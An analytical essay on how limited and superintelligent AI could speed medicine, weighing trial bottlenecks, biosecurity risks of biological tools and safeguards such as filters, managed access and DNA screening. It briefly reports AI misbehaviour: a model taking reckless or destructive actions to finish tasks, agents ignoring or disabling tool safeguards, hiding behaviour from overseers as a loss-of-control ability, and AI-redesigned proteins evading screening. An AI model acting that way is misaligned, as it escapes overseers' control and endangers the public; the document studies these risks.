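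*Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025) provides some evidence that tracing where an agent's output came from helps find errors. The researchers built ChemEAGLE, a team of agents that reads chemical reactions from the diagrams in papers, and compared it with two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. They checked whether each molecule had been copied from a specialised tool's output or written by the agent itself. ChemEAGLE copied 97 to 98% of its molecules. The general agents copied fewer than 60%, and they had written 71 to 80% of their wrong molecules themselves. A laboratory could therefore find most of these errors by checking every molecule not copied from a tool, though it would also have to check many correct ones.

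A fifth of the statements in the Kosmos audit were wrong, even though every one had a citation. Citations mainly make checking faster, because a reviewer can go straight to the relevant paper or code.

Independent replication is stronger evidence. For one of its new findings, Kosmos compared brain cells from mice of different ages to explain why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where Alzheimer's disease begins, are so vulnerable. It found that these neurons' genes for flippases, proteins that keep a certain fat on the inner side of the cell membrane, gradually become less active. When this fat appears on the outside, it signals immune cells to eat the cell.

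The researchers first looked for the pattern in another research group's mouse data, then had an agent repeat the analysis several times on the original data. Both checks confirmed the pattern, although the changes in the other group's data were smaller. Brain cells from people with Alzheimer's showed a similar trend. Repeating the analysis on the same data can expose a programming error but will repeat any flaw in the data, so the other group's data are much stronger evidence. None of these results prove that the loss of flippases kills neurons. That would take an experiment that restores the flippases.

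### Automated laboratories and human reviewers

Automated laboratories address the shortage of experiments directly. In the screening example, a laboratory that could run 575 experiments could test everything the looser filter flagged and wouldn't need the stricter one. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a demonstration by Ginkgo Bioworks, whose robots stand on wheeled carts that staff can rearrange for different procedures. Visitors typed in experiments in ordinary language, and by the afternoon the laboratory was running dozens at once. Ginkgo's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the product, says scientists can start an experiment in the evening and have the data by morning.

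Ginkgo's earlier work with GPT-5 showed how useful automated laboratories are when the result is a single number that robots can measure within hours, but many experiments don't produce such a result. Google DeepMind, which is itself investing in automated laboratories, says they suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are still at an early stage. Automation also can't make cells grow faster. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents and 1% saw it doing so in the laboratory. The question was about AI in general, so it doesn't measure how well robots work.

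Drug companies rely on human review for anything important. Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance, the industry group behind the survey, told R&D World that companies are settling on a firm rule that a person must look at a language model's output before it goes to a regulator. This protects the regulator, but the review comes at the end, after a wrong answer may have influenced months of work. Reviews after companies choose a target and again after they choose a molecule would catch errors while they are cheaper to fix.

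The Kosmos audit is fairly good evidence that experts can find errors if they have time to redo the work. Reviewers who only read a finished report will probably find fewer. O'Connell, writing about drug manufacturing in *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, warns that people may miss rare but critical flaws as systems become more reliable. If reviewers found a mistake in one statement in a thousand rather than one in five, they might become less alert and start approving everything.

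Laboratories can make better use of reviewers by sending them the claims most likely to be wrong. In the Kosmos audit, the 19 synthesis statements contained eight of the 21 errors. If every statement took equally long to check, a reviewer who checked only the synthesis statements would have found 38% of the errors with 19% of the work.

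## What greater intelligence would add to medicine

A much more intelligent AI would presumably make fewer mistakes for reviewers to catch, and it might think of treatments that no person or less capable system would. How much patients would gain depends on how much a shortage of good thinking holds medicine back, and people who know both AI and biology well disagree widely about how much that is.

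### A century of biology in ten years

The best-known optimistic answer is Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, who worked in biology before he ran the AI company Anthropic, imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a huge number of AI systems that are somewhat smarter than the best human scientists and work much faster.

Amodei borrows the economic concept of marginal returns, the extra output from adding one more unit of an input while everything else stays the same. An air force with more pilots than planes, for example, gains nothing from another pilot. He wants people to ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Once intelligence is plentiful, other factors limit progress. In biology, he expects these to be the slow pace of experiments, the lack of clean data, and the complexity of the body, where changing one thing affects many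 others. Clinical trials add human obstacles such as bureaucracy.

Amodei thinks these limits still leave room for enormous progress. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and he argues that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. Most are new ways to measure living things or change them precisely, like CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene editor. The same few people tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come years earlier, since biologists knew about CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Successful projects often had little money. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so different teams can pursue them at the same time.

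Research at ten times the usual rate would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. More teams can work in parallel, but each team still has to run its experiments, learn from the failures and try again.

His evidence has other explanations. A scientist who makes one big discovery gets money, equipment and the best students, which help with the next. Also, in the 25 years before CRISPR became a gene editor, researchers had to sequence viruses and find that their DNA matched pieces of the bacterial system, show in 2007 that the system protects bacteria from infection, and discover a missing piece of RNA in 2011. A cleverer group would surely have been faster, but it couldn't have worked all this out from what biologists knew in the 1980s.

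A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum discussion of Amodei's essay, objects that he gives no reason why AI should stop slightly above the best humans. In a note to the essay, Amodei says he expects AI to build more powerful AI, but thinks this will affect science less than people imagine because intelligence has diminishing returns. So on his account, most of the medical benefit comes from having a great many first-rate researchers, and much less from a mind far beyond them. His virtual researchers are still well above moderately capable AI. They would plan whole projects and direct robots or human technicians with a good deal of autonomy.

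### Data, biology and incentives

Javorsky's *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (March 2026, also known as *AI vs Cancer*) argues that Amodei and others have misidentified the problem. She cites estimates that the doubling time of medical knowledge fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, while the number of new drugs a year stayed roughly flat. The five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer was about 20% when her father was diagnosed with it and 21.9% fourteen years later.

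Javorsky thinks that AI does best where the rules are complete or the data are plentiful, as in chess or image recognition, and that medicine has neither. Biology also takes time, so researchers can't learn whether a drug slows a disease any faster than the disease progresses.

Companies also don't always develop the drugs that patients need. Marcus repeats two of Javorsky's examples. A new antibiotic earns little because doctors have to use it sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant. Tanespimycin, a cancer drug, was difficult to make and its patent was close to expiring, so its owner could hardly justify spending more on it. Javorsky calls American healthcare a coordination failure, in which everyone can see the system collapsing but nobody can escape it alone.

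She does want more AI in medicine. Current systems already help find drugs, predict toxicity and run trials, and she would put the money into those. She compares the National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion she expects private investors to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. Much of the $540 billion pays for data centres that also run ordinary services, so cancer research would not otherwise get that sum.

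Her figures on medical knowledge don't show that intelligence has stopped mattering, because a doubling in the number of papers gives scientists more to read without making them smarter. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same growth. It argues that scientists have specialised so narrowly that they can't follow neighbouring fields, and that an AI trained on all the fields could translate between them.

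Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, makes a narrower and stronger case about drug development. She argues that the main obstacle is clinical trials, which are slow and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. The number of new drugs per dollar of research has fallen for decades (about 80-fold since 1950, according to OpenAI), while scientific tools have improved enormously. Teslo also mentions Adaptimmune, which brought two important treatments for rare cancers to market but is still struggling to survive because they cost so much to develop.

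Teslo's most convincing example is "baby KJ". In 2025, doctors and scientists made a gene-editing treatment for this one infant in six months. According to Teslo, the science needed to do the same for another child already exists, but manufacturing is too expensive, partly because of regulatory requirements. A superintelligence could perhaps find a cheaper way to make the treatment, but changing the requirements would help sooner.

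Marcus largely agrees with Javorsky but thinks she underrates how much the right algorithm matters. Many drugs probably fail because they help only some patients and nobody knows which ones. He quotes the head of Eli Lilly, David Ricks, who says current models learned human language and aren't particularly good at chemistry or biology questions. If Marcus is right, better AI would help a lot, and a thousand copies of today's models would not be a good substitute.

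### How much time better thinking could save

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 4.5 years of laboratory and other preclinical work and 7.5 years of trials. These are close to OpenAI's figures for the industry. If AI makes the preclinical work s times as fast and leaves the trials alone, the whole programme speeds up by

12 / (4.5/s + 7.5).

The result never exceeds 1.6, however large s becomes. OpenAI also cites an estimate that AI tools could shorten trials by more than 20%, so the table includes that possibility.

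| What AI changes | Preclinical years | Trial years | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 7.5 | 12 | 1 |
| Preclinical work 3 times as fast | 1.5 | 7.5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Preclinical work instant | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Preclinical work 3 times as fast, trials 20% shorter | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Preclinical work instant, trials 80% shorter | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8 |

AI that makes preclinical work three times as fast saves three years, and a superintelligence that made it instant would save only another year and a half. The more modest system would save as much time as the superintelligence if it also shortened trials by a fifth. So if trials take most of the time and nobody can shorten them much, limited AI can save most of the time that any AI could.

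But if intelligence is not what limits medicine, superintelligence would add little, and so would a thousand lesser systems. People who favour limited AI would contradict themselves if they used Javorsky's argument against superintelligence and then promised many cures from teams of agents. A consistent position is that today's AI will make some useful savings, and that further progress depends on money, better data and reform.

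Amodei's forecast, however, depends on much shorter trials. If trials stay at their present length, a drug has to enter them within two and a half years of the arrival of his "country of geniuses" to reach patients within ten. He thinks a drug that works very well could go through the whole process in about a year.

Raising the share of drugs that succeed in trials from 10% to 20% would double the number of approvals and shorten the wait for a first treatment, even if no trial ran any faster. Suppose companies test three drugs for a disease at once, and start three new ones only if all three fail. With a 10% success rate, the chance that at least one of the three works is 27%, so finding a treatment takes 3.7 rounds on average, or about 28 years of trials. With a 20% rate, the chance is 49% and the average wait is about 15 years. Real companies drop failed drugs early and overlap their projects,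 so the waits would be shorter, but a better success rate would still save years.

### Choosing candidates that will work in people

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) show why success rates are so sensitive to how companies choose their drug candidates. They wanted to explain why the research cost per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010 even though research tools improved. Through the 1980s and 1990s, the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s.

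Their explanation depends on predictive validity, which they measure as the correlation between how candidates rank on an early test and how they rank on a later, more definitive one, such as a large trial. The early test can be a chemical assay, a study in mice or even an experienced chemist's gut feeling. When good candidates are rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 can help as much as testing ten or even 100 times as many candidates.

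In a simplified version of their model, 1 in 100 candidates would work in patients, both scores follow a bell curve, and a laboratory takes forward only the candidate with the best early score. With 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.4 between the two scores, the chosen candidate has about a 13% chance of working. Screening 10,000 candidates raises this to about 20%. Keeping 1,000 candidates and raising the correlation to 0.5 gives about 21%. With 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.6, the chance is about 32%, compared with about 27% for 100,000 candidates at 0.4.

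A large team of modest systems can easily produce and score the extra 99,000 candidates. Raising the correlation is harder because it takes a better test or a better understanding of the disease. In the screening example, too, a stricter filter did more good than extra hypotheses.

Many of the tests that drug companies rely on are poor. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, a review, cites estimates that 75 to 90% of preclinical results from leading journals can't be reproduced by other laboratories. It also reports that there is no evidence in stroke research that success in animals carries over to patients. Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average test has also got worse over time, because once a good disease model has led to good drugs, companies have less reason to study that disease, so they move on to diseases with worse models.

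Scannell and Bosley's work gives Amodei some support. They suggest that the shortage of valid disease models may be the main thing holding back drug research, and he expects a great many brilliant researchers to make discoveries such as new kinds of disease model. But scientists can also raise predictive validity with ordinary methods. Teslo notes that the long fall in productivity seems to have eased in the last decade, partly because genetic evidence has made research better at predicting what will work. AI has yet to show a clear gain in predicting success, since AI-derived drugs have so far done about as well as others in Phase 2 trials.

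### Getting round the limits

Amodei's main reply to the bottleneck argument is that many limits hold only in the short run. A superintelligence could invent a cell culture that replaces an animal experiment, or an instrument that measures something nobody has measured.

An article in Transformer questions whether it could do so quickly. Meteorologists can simulate the atmosphere because they have equations for it, but nobody knows the equations for a body, and an AI cannot learn from measurements that nobody has made. Old data is of limited help because researchers recorded much of it in notebooks or on forgotten disks and left out important details. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company that works on ageing, says in the article that robots still struggle with biology experiments and that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of primate lifespan.

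In a forum debate titled *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, one participant suggests that a superintelligence could run trillions of tiny experiments on chips, study zebrafish that develop cancer in two to four weeks, and simulate the body from its atoms up. The original poster replies that biology has no first principles to simulate from. Simulation does seem very far-fetched. Mass experiments are more plausible, because they would create the missing data instead of requiring it. But a zebrafish tumour is one more disease model with its own predictive validity, and if its results correlate poorly with what happens in patients, even a trillion experiments will only measure precisely what happens in the model.

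Biomarkers could save more time. A biomarker is something doctors can measure early, such as a protein in the blood. If it reliably predicts how patients will do, a trial can measure it instead of waiting for them to recover or die. But a plausible biomarker can mislead. In the late 1980s, American researchers tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors expected this to prevent sudden death, but more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on placebo.

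To validate a biomarker, researchers therefore need trials that record both the marker and the final outcome. Transformer points out that AI could find biomarkers that make trials faster, but only with data from trials run at their present speed. A superintelligence might learn more from past trials than people have, though those trials provide little evidence about entirely new kinds of drug. Once a marker has been validated, every later trial for that disease can use it. Greater intelligence could therefore add rather little in its first years and a lot afterwards.

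Better drugs would also make trials smaller. Amodei says trials are slow largely because they have to detect the small effects of drugs that barely work, such as a cancer drug that adds a few months of life. A standard trial needs roughly 16/d² patients per group, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. A trial of a weak drug (d = 0.2) therefore needs about 400 patients per group, while a trial of a strong one (d = 0.8) needs only 25, which researchers can recruit much faster.

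Amodei's example is the Covid-19 vaccines, which went through the process in nine months. They worked extremely well, but the virus was also spreading so fast that researchers could count infections within weeks. A trial that tests whether patients remain cancer-free for five years still takes five years after the last patient joins, however good the drug is. According to Transformer, Teslo objects that a better chance of success doesn't make it faster to prove that a drug works. She is right about the follow-up, but less so about the time it takes to find patients.

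They also want different reforms. Teslo wants more and faster early trials in people, because better models need human data most. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asks regulators to prepare to loosen their requirements. He warns that AI will otherwise produce more new drugs than the system can handle. He wants standards under which AI simulation could replace some animal tests and narrow the range of doses in trials. He would also allow synthetic control arms, in which researchers compare treated patients with records or models of untreated ones instead of recruiting a second group.

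In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi propose that regulators ask what uncertainty each trial is supposed to resolve. For a close copy of an existing biological drug, chemical analysis may already have resolved it. For the first drug against an untested cause of Alzheimer's disease, they would insist on a real trial, even if an AI predicted with high confidence that the drug would work. Under that rule, treatments based on biology nobody has understood before would get the fewest shortcuts, and those are the treatments that would most need a superintelligence.

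Some of these reforms are possible with today's AI. In December 2025 the FDA approved its first AI tool for drug development, which assesses liver disease in trials. OpenAI describes a planned trial for FOXG1 syndrome, a rare brain disorder, that will compare patients against symptom histories from medical records.

Teslo says someone from an AI laboratory told her at a dinner that her work on trial policy was pointless, because AI would soon be persuasive enough to overcome political resistance. An AI that could persuade a government to drop its drug rules would be a good example of what safety researchers fear.

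### A disputed enzyme

Giving weaker and stronger models the same unsolved problem would provide better evidence of what intelligence adds. The evidence so far is mostly single successes by leading models. In one of OpenAI's examples, a researcher gave GPT-5 Pro the anonymised case of a patient with a severe gut reaction to wheat, and the model ranked dupilumab, an eczema drug, as the best option. Doctors had already found by accident that the drug worked in this patient, but hadn't yet published the finding. It is hard to know how difficult the question was without seeing weaker models' answers.

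Anthropic made a bigger claim in September 2026, when it announced the first result from its new biology laboratory in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a row of short, repeating pieces of DNA beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. People wrote the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided which leads to follow.

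Other scientists had already identified the enzyme, which copies RNA into DNA, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic claims only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the wider system, whose function is still unknown. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. Amodei described the finding as preliminary and acknowledged that a Stanford team had independently reported a comparable system. Outside scientists have not yet reviewed the paper.

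Within days, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen said the finding matched research his team had been sharing with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* adds that the biologist, Mestre, had worked on the system for four years without publishing and had used Claude regularly for three. He asks whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or partly by drawing on his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to records of that input.

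Outsiders can't settle this from public information. If Anthropic is right, two groups found the same thing independently, which makes the finding more credible. If Claude did pick up the idea from Mestre's team, the case resembles the one in which Co-Scientist recovered an answer that Penadés's laboratory already had. Either way, a human team seems to have found the system too, though it took years.

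The search was also easy to divide, with each agent taking roughly 210 genes. The result is decent evidence that large teams of capable general agents can be useful, but it does little to show that medicine needs anything smarter. If the new system does turn out to edit genes, patients will probably have to wait for treatments based on it. Scientists first used CRISPR to cut DNA at chosen places in 2012, and the FDA approved the first CRISPR-based treatment in late 2023.

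### The cost of waiting

If a superintelligence would cure people sooner, then more people will die if it is delayed, and people who favour limited AI should be willing to say how many. Suppose it would prevent a quarter of all cancer deaths, in addition to those that limited AI could prevent. Nearly ten million people die of cancer each year, so a ten-year delay would lead to about 25 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would mean about 8.3 billion deaths. On these numbers, the delay would reduce expected deaths if it lowered the probability of such a catastrophe by more than 0.3 percentage points.

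On a more optimistic view of superintelligence, delaying it would have to lower the risk by more to be worthwhile. OpenAI attributes 74% of deaths worldwide to cancer, heart disease and other noncommunicable diseases, which comes to about 44 million a year. If a superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths and limited AI could prevent none, a ten-year delay would result in about 440 million deaths, and the delay would have to lower the risk by about 5 percentage points to justify them.

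Both calculations treat all deaths as equal and count only people alive today. The diseases in question mostly kill older people, while a catastrophe would also kill children. Counting years of life would therefore lower the acceptable risk of catastrophe, and counting future generations would lower it enormously.

But the benefit of a delay depends on how much it reduces the risk, which can be far less than the risk itself. If ten more years of safety research lower the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, the delay is worth it in the first case but not in the second. If one country waits while another builds the same system, people die because of a delay that barely reduces the risk.

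The number of deaths caused by delaying superintelligence therefore also depends on the bottleneck dispute. It would be small if Javorsky is right, because superintelligence wouldn't have saved many lives, but it could be hundreds of millions if Amodei is right. Amodei nevertheless called in September 2026 for AI development to slow down because of its risks. The calculations also assume that society would be safe from a comparable catastrophe while it relied on limited AI, which is most doubtful in biology.

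## The dangers of narrow and moderately capable biological AI

Limited AI would still pose two dangers if superintelligence were delayed. One is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can't regain it without extreme losses, if at all. The other is misuse, in which a system works as its user intends, but the user intends to hurt people. Making a system narrow greatly reduces the risk of losing control of it, but does much less to prevent misuse.

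According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an AI could cause a loss of control only if it had abilities such as hiding its behaviour from its overseers, carrying out long plans and blocking people's countermeasures. It would also need a tendency to use those abilities harmfully, and to be deployed where it had the chance. A protein-design program has none of these abilities. For example, it can't deceive its overseers because it has no representation of them.

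Someone who misuses that program already has a goal and can plan and deceive. They lack some technical skill, which a narrow tool may supply. Narrowness still reduces the danger a little, because a tool that does one step leaves the person to manage all the others.

Several of the proposals for limited AI deal mainly with loss of control. Hubinger's STEM AI, which would know nothing about people, could still be very good at the chemistry of poisons. Aguirre's caps on computing power would leave models like AlphaFold available to biologists, and therefore to everyone else. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out a similar gap in rules that require developers to report models trained with a lot of computing power. Computing power is a good guide to what a chatbot can do, but nobody knows how well it predicts what a biological tool can do, so a dangerous tool could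 fall below the reporting threshold.

Moderately capable agents carry some of both dangers. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at a sufficient level. Agents have improved since. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's Mythos 5 model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, although the company rated the overall risk from such behaviour as very low.

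### What narrow models have shown

In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, tested whether their drug-design software could be dangerous. The software normally avoided toxic molecules. After a trivial change it looked for them instead, and in under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including some known chemical weapons.

Nobody made or tested the new molecules, and the Tox21 results suggest that such predictions are often wrong. An attacker would also have to obtain ingredients and make the substance. But the demonstration shows why it is hard to build a safe version of such a tool, since a program can't steer away from toxic molecules unless it can recognise them.

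*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a National Academies committee that advises the US government, assessed three harmful uses of biological models. It concluded that existing tools could design toxins, though the harm would probably stay local. Tools might also predict a few specific features that affect disease severity, but they lacked the data to do this well. No tool could design a new virus, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train a tool to do so. The report added that someone must physically make a design before it can hurt anyone, and that AI tools don't necessarily make production easier.

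Part of this assessment was soon out of date. Later in 2025, researchers used a model trained on DNA to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that some of the resulting viruses could infect and kill bacteria in the laboratory. They were modified versions of a natural virus, they can't infect people, and only 16 of roughly 300 designs worked. The committee had recommended "if-then" rules, including one that the government should assess the risk of weapons if a model could predictably generate a new virus able to reproduce. Success with about 5% of designs is hardly predictable, but it is much closer to that condition than the state of the field the committee described a few months earlier.

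The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, conducted the broadest survey of such tools. According to Zakaria, who works at RAND, the analysts found 1,131 tools, identified 367 that might have leading capabilities, and chose 57 to examine. They rated each one on its maturity, its availability, and the abilities that could help with misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools in the red category of high concern and 15 in amber. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source, so anyone could download them.

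The analysts chose the 57 tools for variety, so the results don't show that 23% of all biological tools are dangerous. The ratings are also only an initial screening, and Zakaria recommends urgent, deeper testing of the priority tools. The ratings will soon be out of date, since most of the 57 tools had appeared within the 18 months before the study.

### Beginners in a laboratory and experts with a stronger model

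General models raise a different worry: they could teach beginners what used to take years of training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far, a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Participants had either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models with their safety filters off. In the summer of 2025, they spent eight weeks working without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, in this case a harmless one that scientists use for gene therapy.

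Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it to a quarter. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

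The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the language-model group, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059). The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

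Language models helped beginners far more with biology tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better still, so the beginners weren't using them as well as they could have. A high score on a written biology test is therefore poor evidence of what an untrained person could do in a laboratory.

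The trial is also old for this field. Its participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and newer systems can run biological software themselves. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company treats the model as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. It judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts a team would need to develop new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

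One piece of evidence was an exercise in defending a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to write a plan. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Six pairs is a very small sample, and nobody carried out the plans. Anthropic's testers also found that the model made arithmetic errors and was weak at coming up with new ideas. The company was assessing its own product, but it had little commercial reason to exaggerate this risk because the conclusion led it to restrict what it sells.

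Anthropic's warning is compatible with the trial's result. Hong and colleagues measured how well beginners did hands-on work with models from 2025, while Anthropic mostly measured how well trained people could plan with a stronger model. If people need expertise to turn advice into working experiments, better models may help skilled attackers first. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of experts who warned in April 2026 that AI is lowering the expertise required for biological misuse. These risks don't require superintelligence, so banning it would not remove them.

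### Can biology keep the useful ability and lose the harmful one?

In some fields, the helpful and harmful abilities are nearly the same. RAND mentions that some tools in its red category help predict which mutations could let a pandemic virus escape people's immunity. Vaccine makers want the same prediction so they can update a vaccine before the new variant spreads.

Other fields depend much less on dangerous knowledge. A scientist working on heart disease or lung scarring rarely needs to know what makes a virus spread between people. Society could therefore restrict AI for dangerous pathogens quite tightly and still get most of the benefit for the diseases that cause the most deaths. Vaccine and antiviral research would suffer, as would some gene therapy, which often uses modified viruses to carry genes into cells. Toxicity prediction would be harder to restrict because every drug programme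 needs it.

Developers can leave dangerous data out of a model's training. Evo 2's training data includes DNA from across the living world but excludes viruses that infect people, animals and plants, and the model did poorly on those viruses. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed texts about biological threats from a language model's training data. The model kept its other abilities and resisted a good deal of retraining, but it could still use the missing information if someone supplied it.

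Filtering training data seems worthwhile for models that don't need the excluded data, but it isn't secure. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, warns that further training may partly restore what developers filtered out. How much filtering hinders research depends on what developers exclude. The National Academies want more research on infectious agents and better biological datasets, but they also treat new datasets as early signs of new dangers. For example, data that linked a virus's genes to the severity of its disease would be valuable to vaccine researchers, but it would also give the government a reason to start testing models.

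Managed access lets vetted people use a tool that others can't. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has proposed that developers assess each tool's risk, offer different levels of access and check that users are legitimate. Google DeepMind already limits AlphaProteo to selected researchers. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few partners and sold the public the same model under the name Fable 5, with filters that block advanced biology.

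The filters hinder legitimate research. HLTH (2026), a health-industry news service, reported that when Fable 5 launched, many biology and chemistry requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admits that it chose broad filters over more precise ones so that it could launch sooner. For a cancer researcher with an innocent question, this means getting a somewhat weaker answer or applying for special access. That is annoying but bearable, especially for a large university, though a small laboratory in a poor country may find it harder to prove that it is legitimate.

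Access controls also can't restrict copies of a tool that thousands of people have already downloaded. According to the Frontier Model Forum, agents may be able to rebuild some of a restricted tool's functions from published papers and open software. Recent experiments suggest that agents may ignore or disable safeguards built into the tools. A survey of 375 biological AI tools, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found safeguards of any kind in only 3%.

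Screening of DNA orders comes later, when someone tries to physically make a design. Many DNA manufacturers compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed them. They worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing, and the improved versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers made none of the proteins, so the danger of the remaining 3% is unknown.

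Screening DNA orders probably hinders research the least, because most orders contain nothing suspicious and scientists can keep using any AI they like. But it protects only against people who order from companies that screen, and in June 2026 campaigners were still asking for screening to be legally required. It also doesn't protect against toxic chemicals, which contain no DNA.

Several imperfect safeguards can work well together. If data exclusion, managed access and screening each stopped 80% of attempts independently, only 0.8% would get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). In practice, an attacker who can defeat one safeguard is more likely to defeat the next, so the combination protects best against beginners and least against a well-funded state.

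### Many open tools or one guarded model

A guarded general model has one owner, who can watch how people use it, block suspicious requests and withdraw it. Nobody can do this for tools on thousands of computers. Even restricted tools become harder to protect as more organisations hold them. If 100 organisations have a copy and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 63% (1 − 0.99^100), assuming leaks are independent, compared with 1% for a single holder.

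But a leak of the general model would be much worse, because the model can help with many steps and explain each one to someone who doesn't understand it. The general model is also a more attractive target. Anthropic thinks that a highly sophisticated state, if it tried hard, could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model.

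Specialised tools are often awkward to use. The user has to choose the right one, prepare the data correctly and understand the output, which keeps out most beginners but few trained biologists. General agents are removing this obstacle by learning to operate the tools. In a beginner's hands, a general model without safeguards is therefore probably more dangerous than a specialised tool. A skilled group may gain more from an open specialised tool that is better than any general model at the one step the group finds difficult, and nobody would see the group use it.

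Many limited systems are therefore not automatically safer from misuse than one powerful system. Open general models are especially worrying because they can help with a broad range of tasks and users can remove their safeguards. Someone who wants to replace a superintelligence with many limited systems would also have to control the few most dangerous tools, and might reasonably leave the rest open.

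Some defences work no matter which AI an attacker used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists drugs that work against many viruses, earlier detection of outbreaks and ways to reduce the spread of disease indoors. RAND proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks in August 2026. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND considers good public health preparation a deterrent because an attack that is likely to fail is less tempting. These defences would also save lives in natural epidemics, and limited AI can help develop them.

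## Whether many limited systems become one powerful one

A protein-design program can't escape human control, and neither can an agent that reads one trial record and stops. But if someone connects thousands of limited systems, gives them a shared memory and lets them divide the work, the result may be a superintelligence rather than a safer substitute for one.

### Speed, numbers and quality

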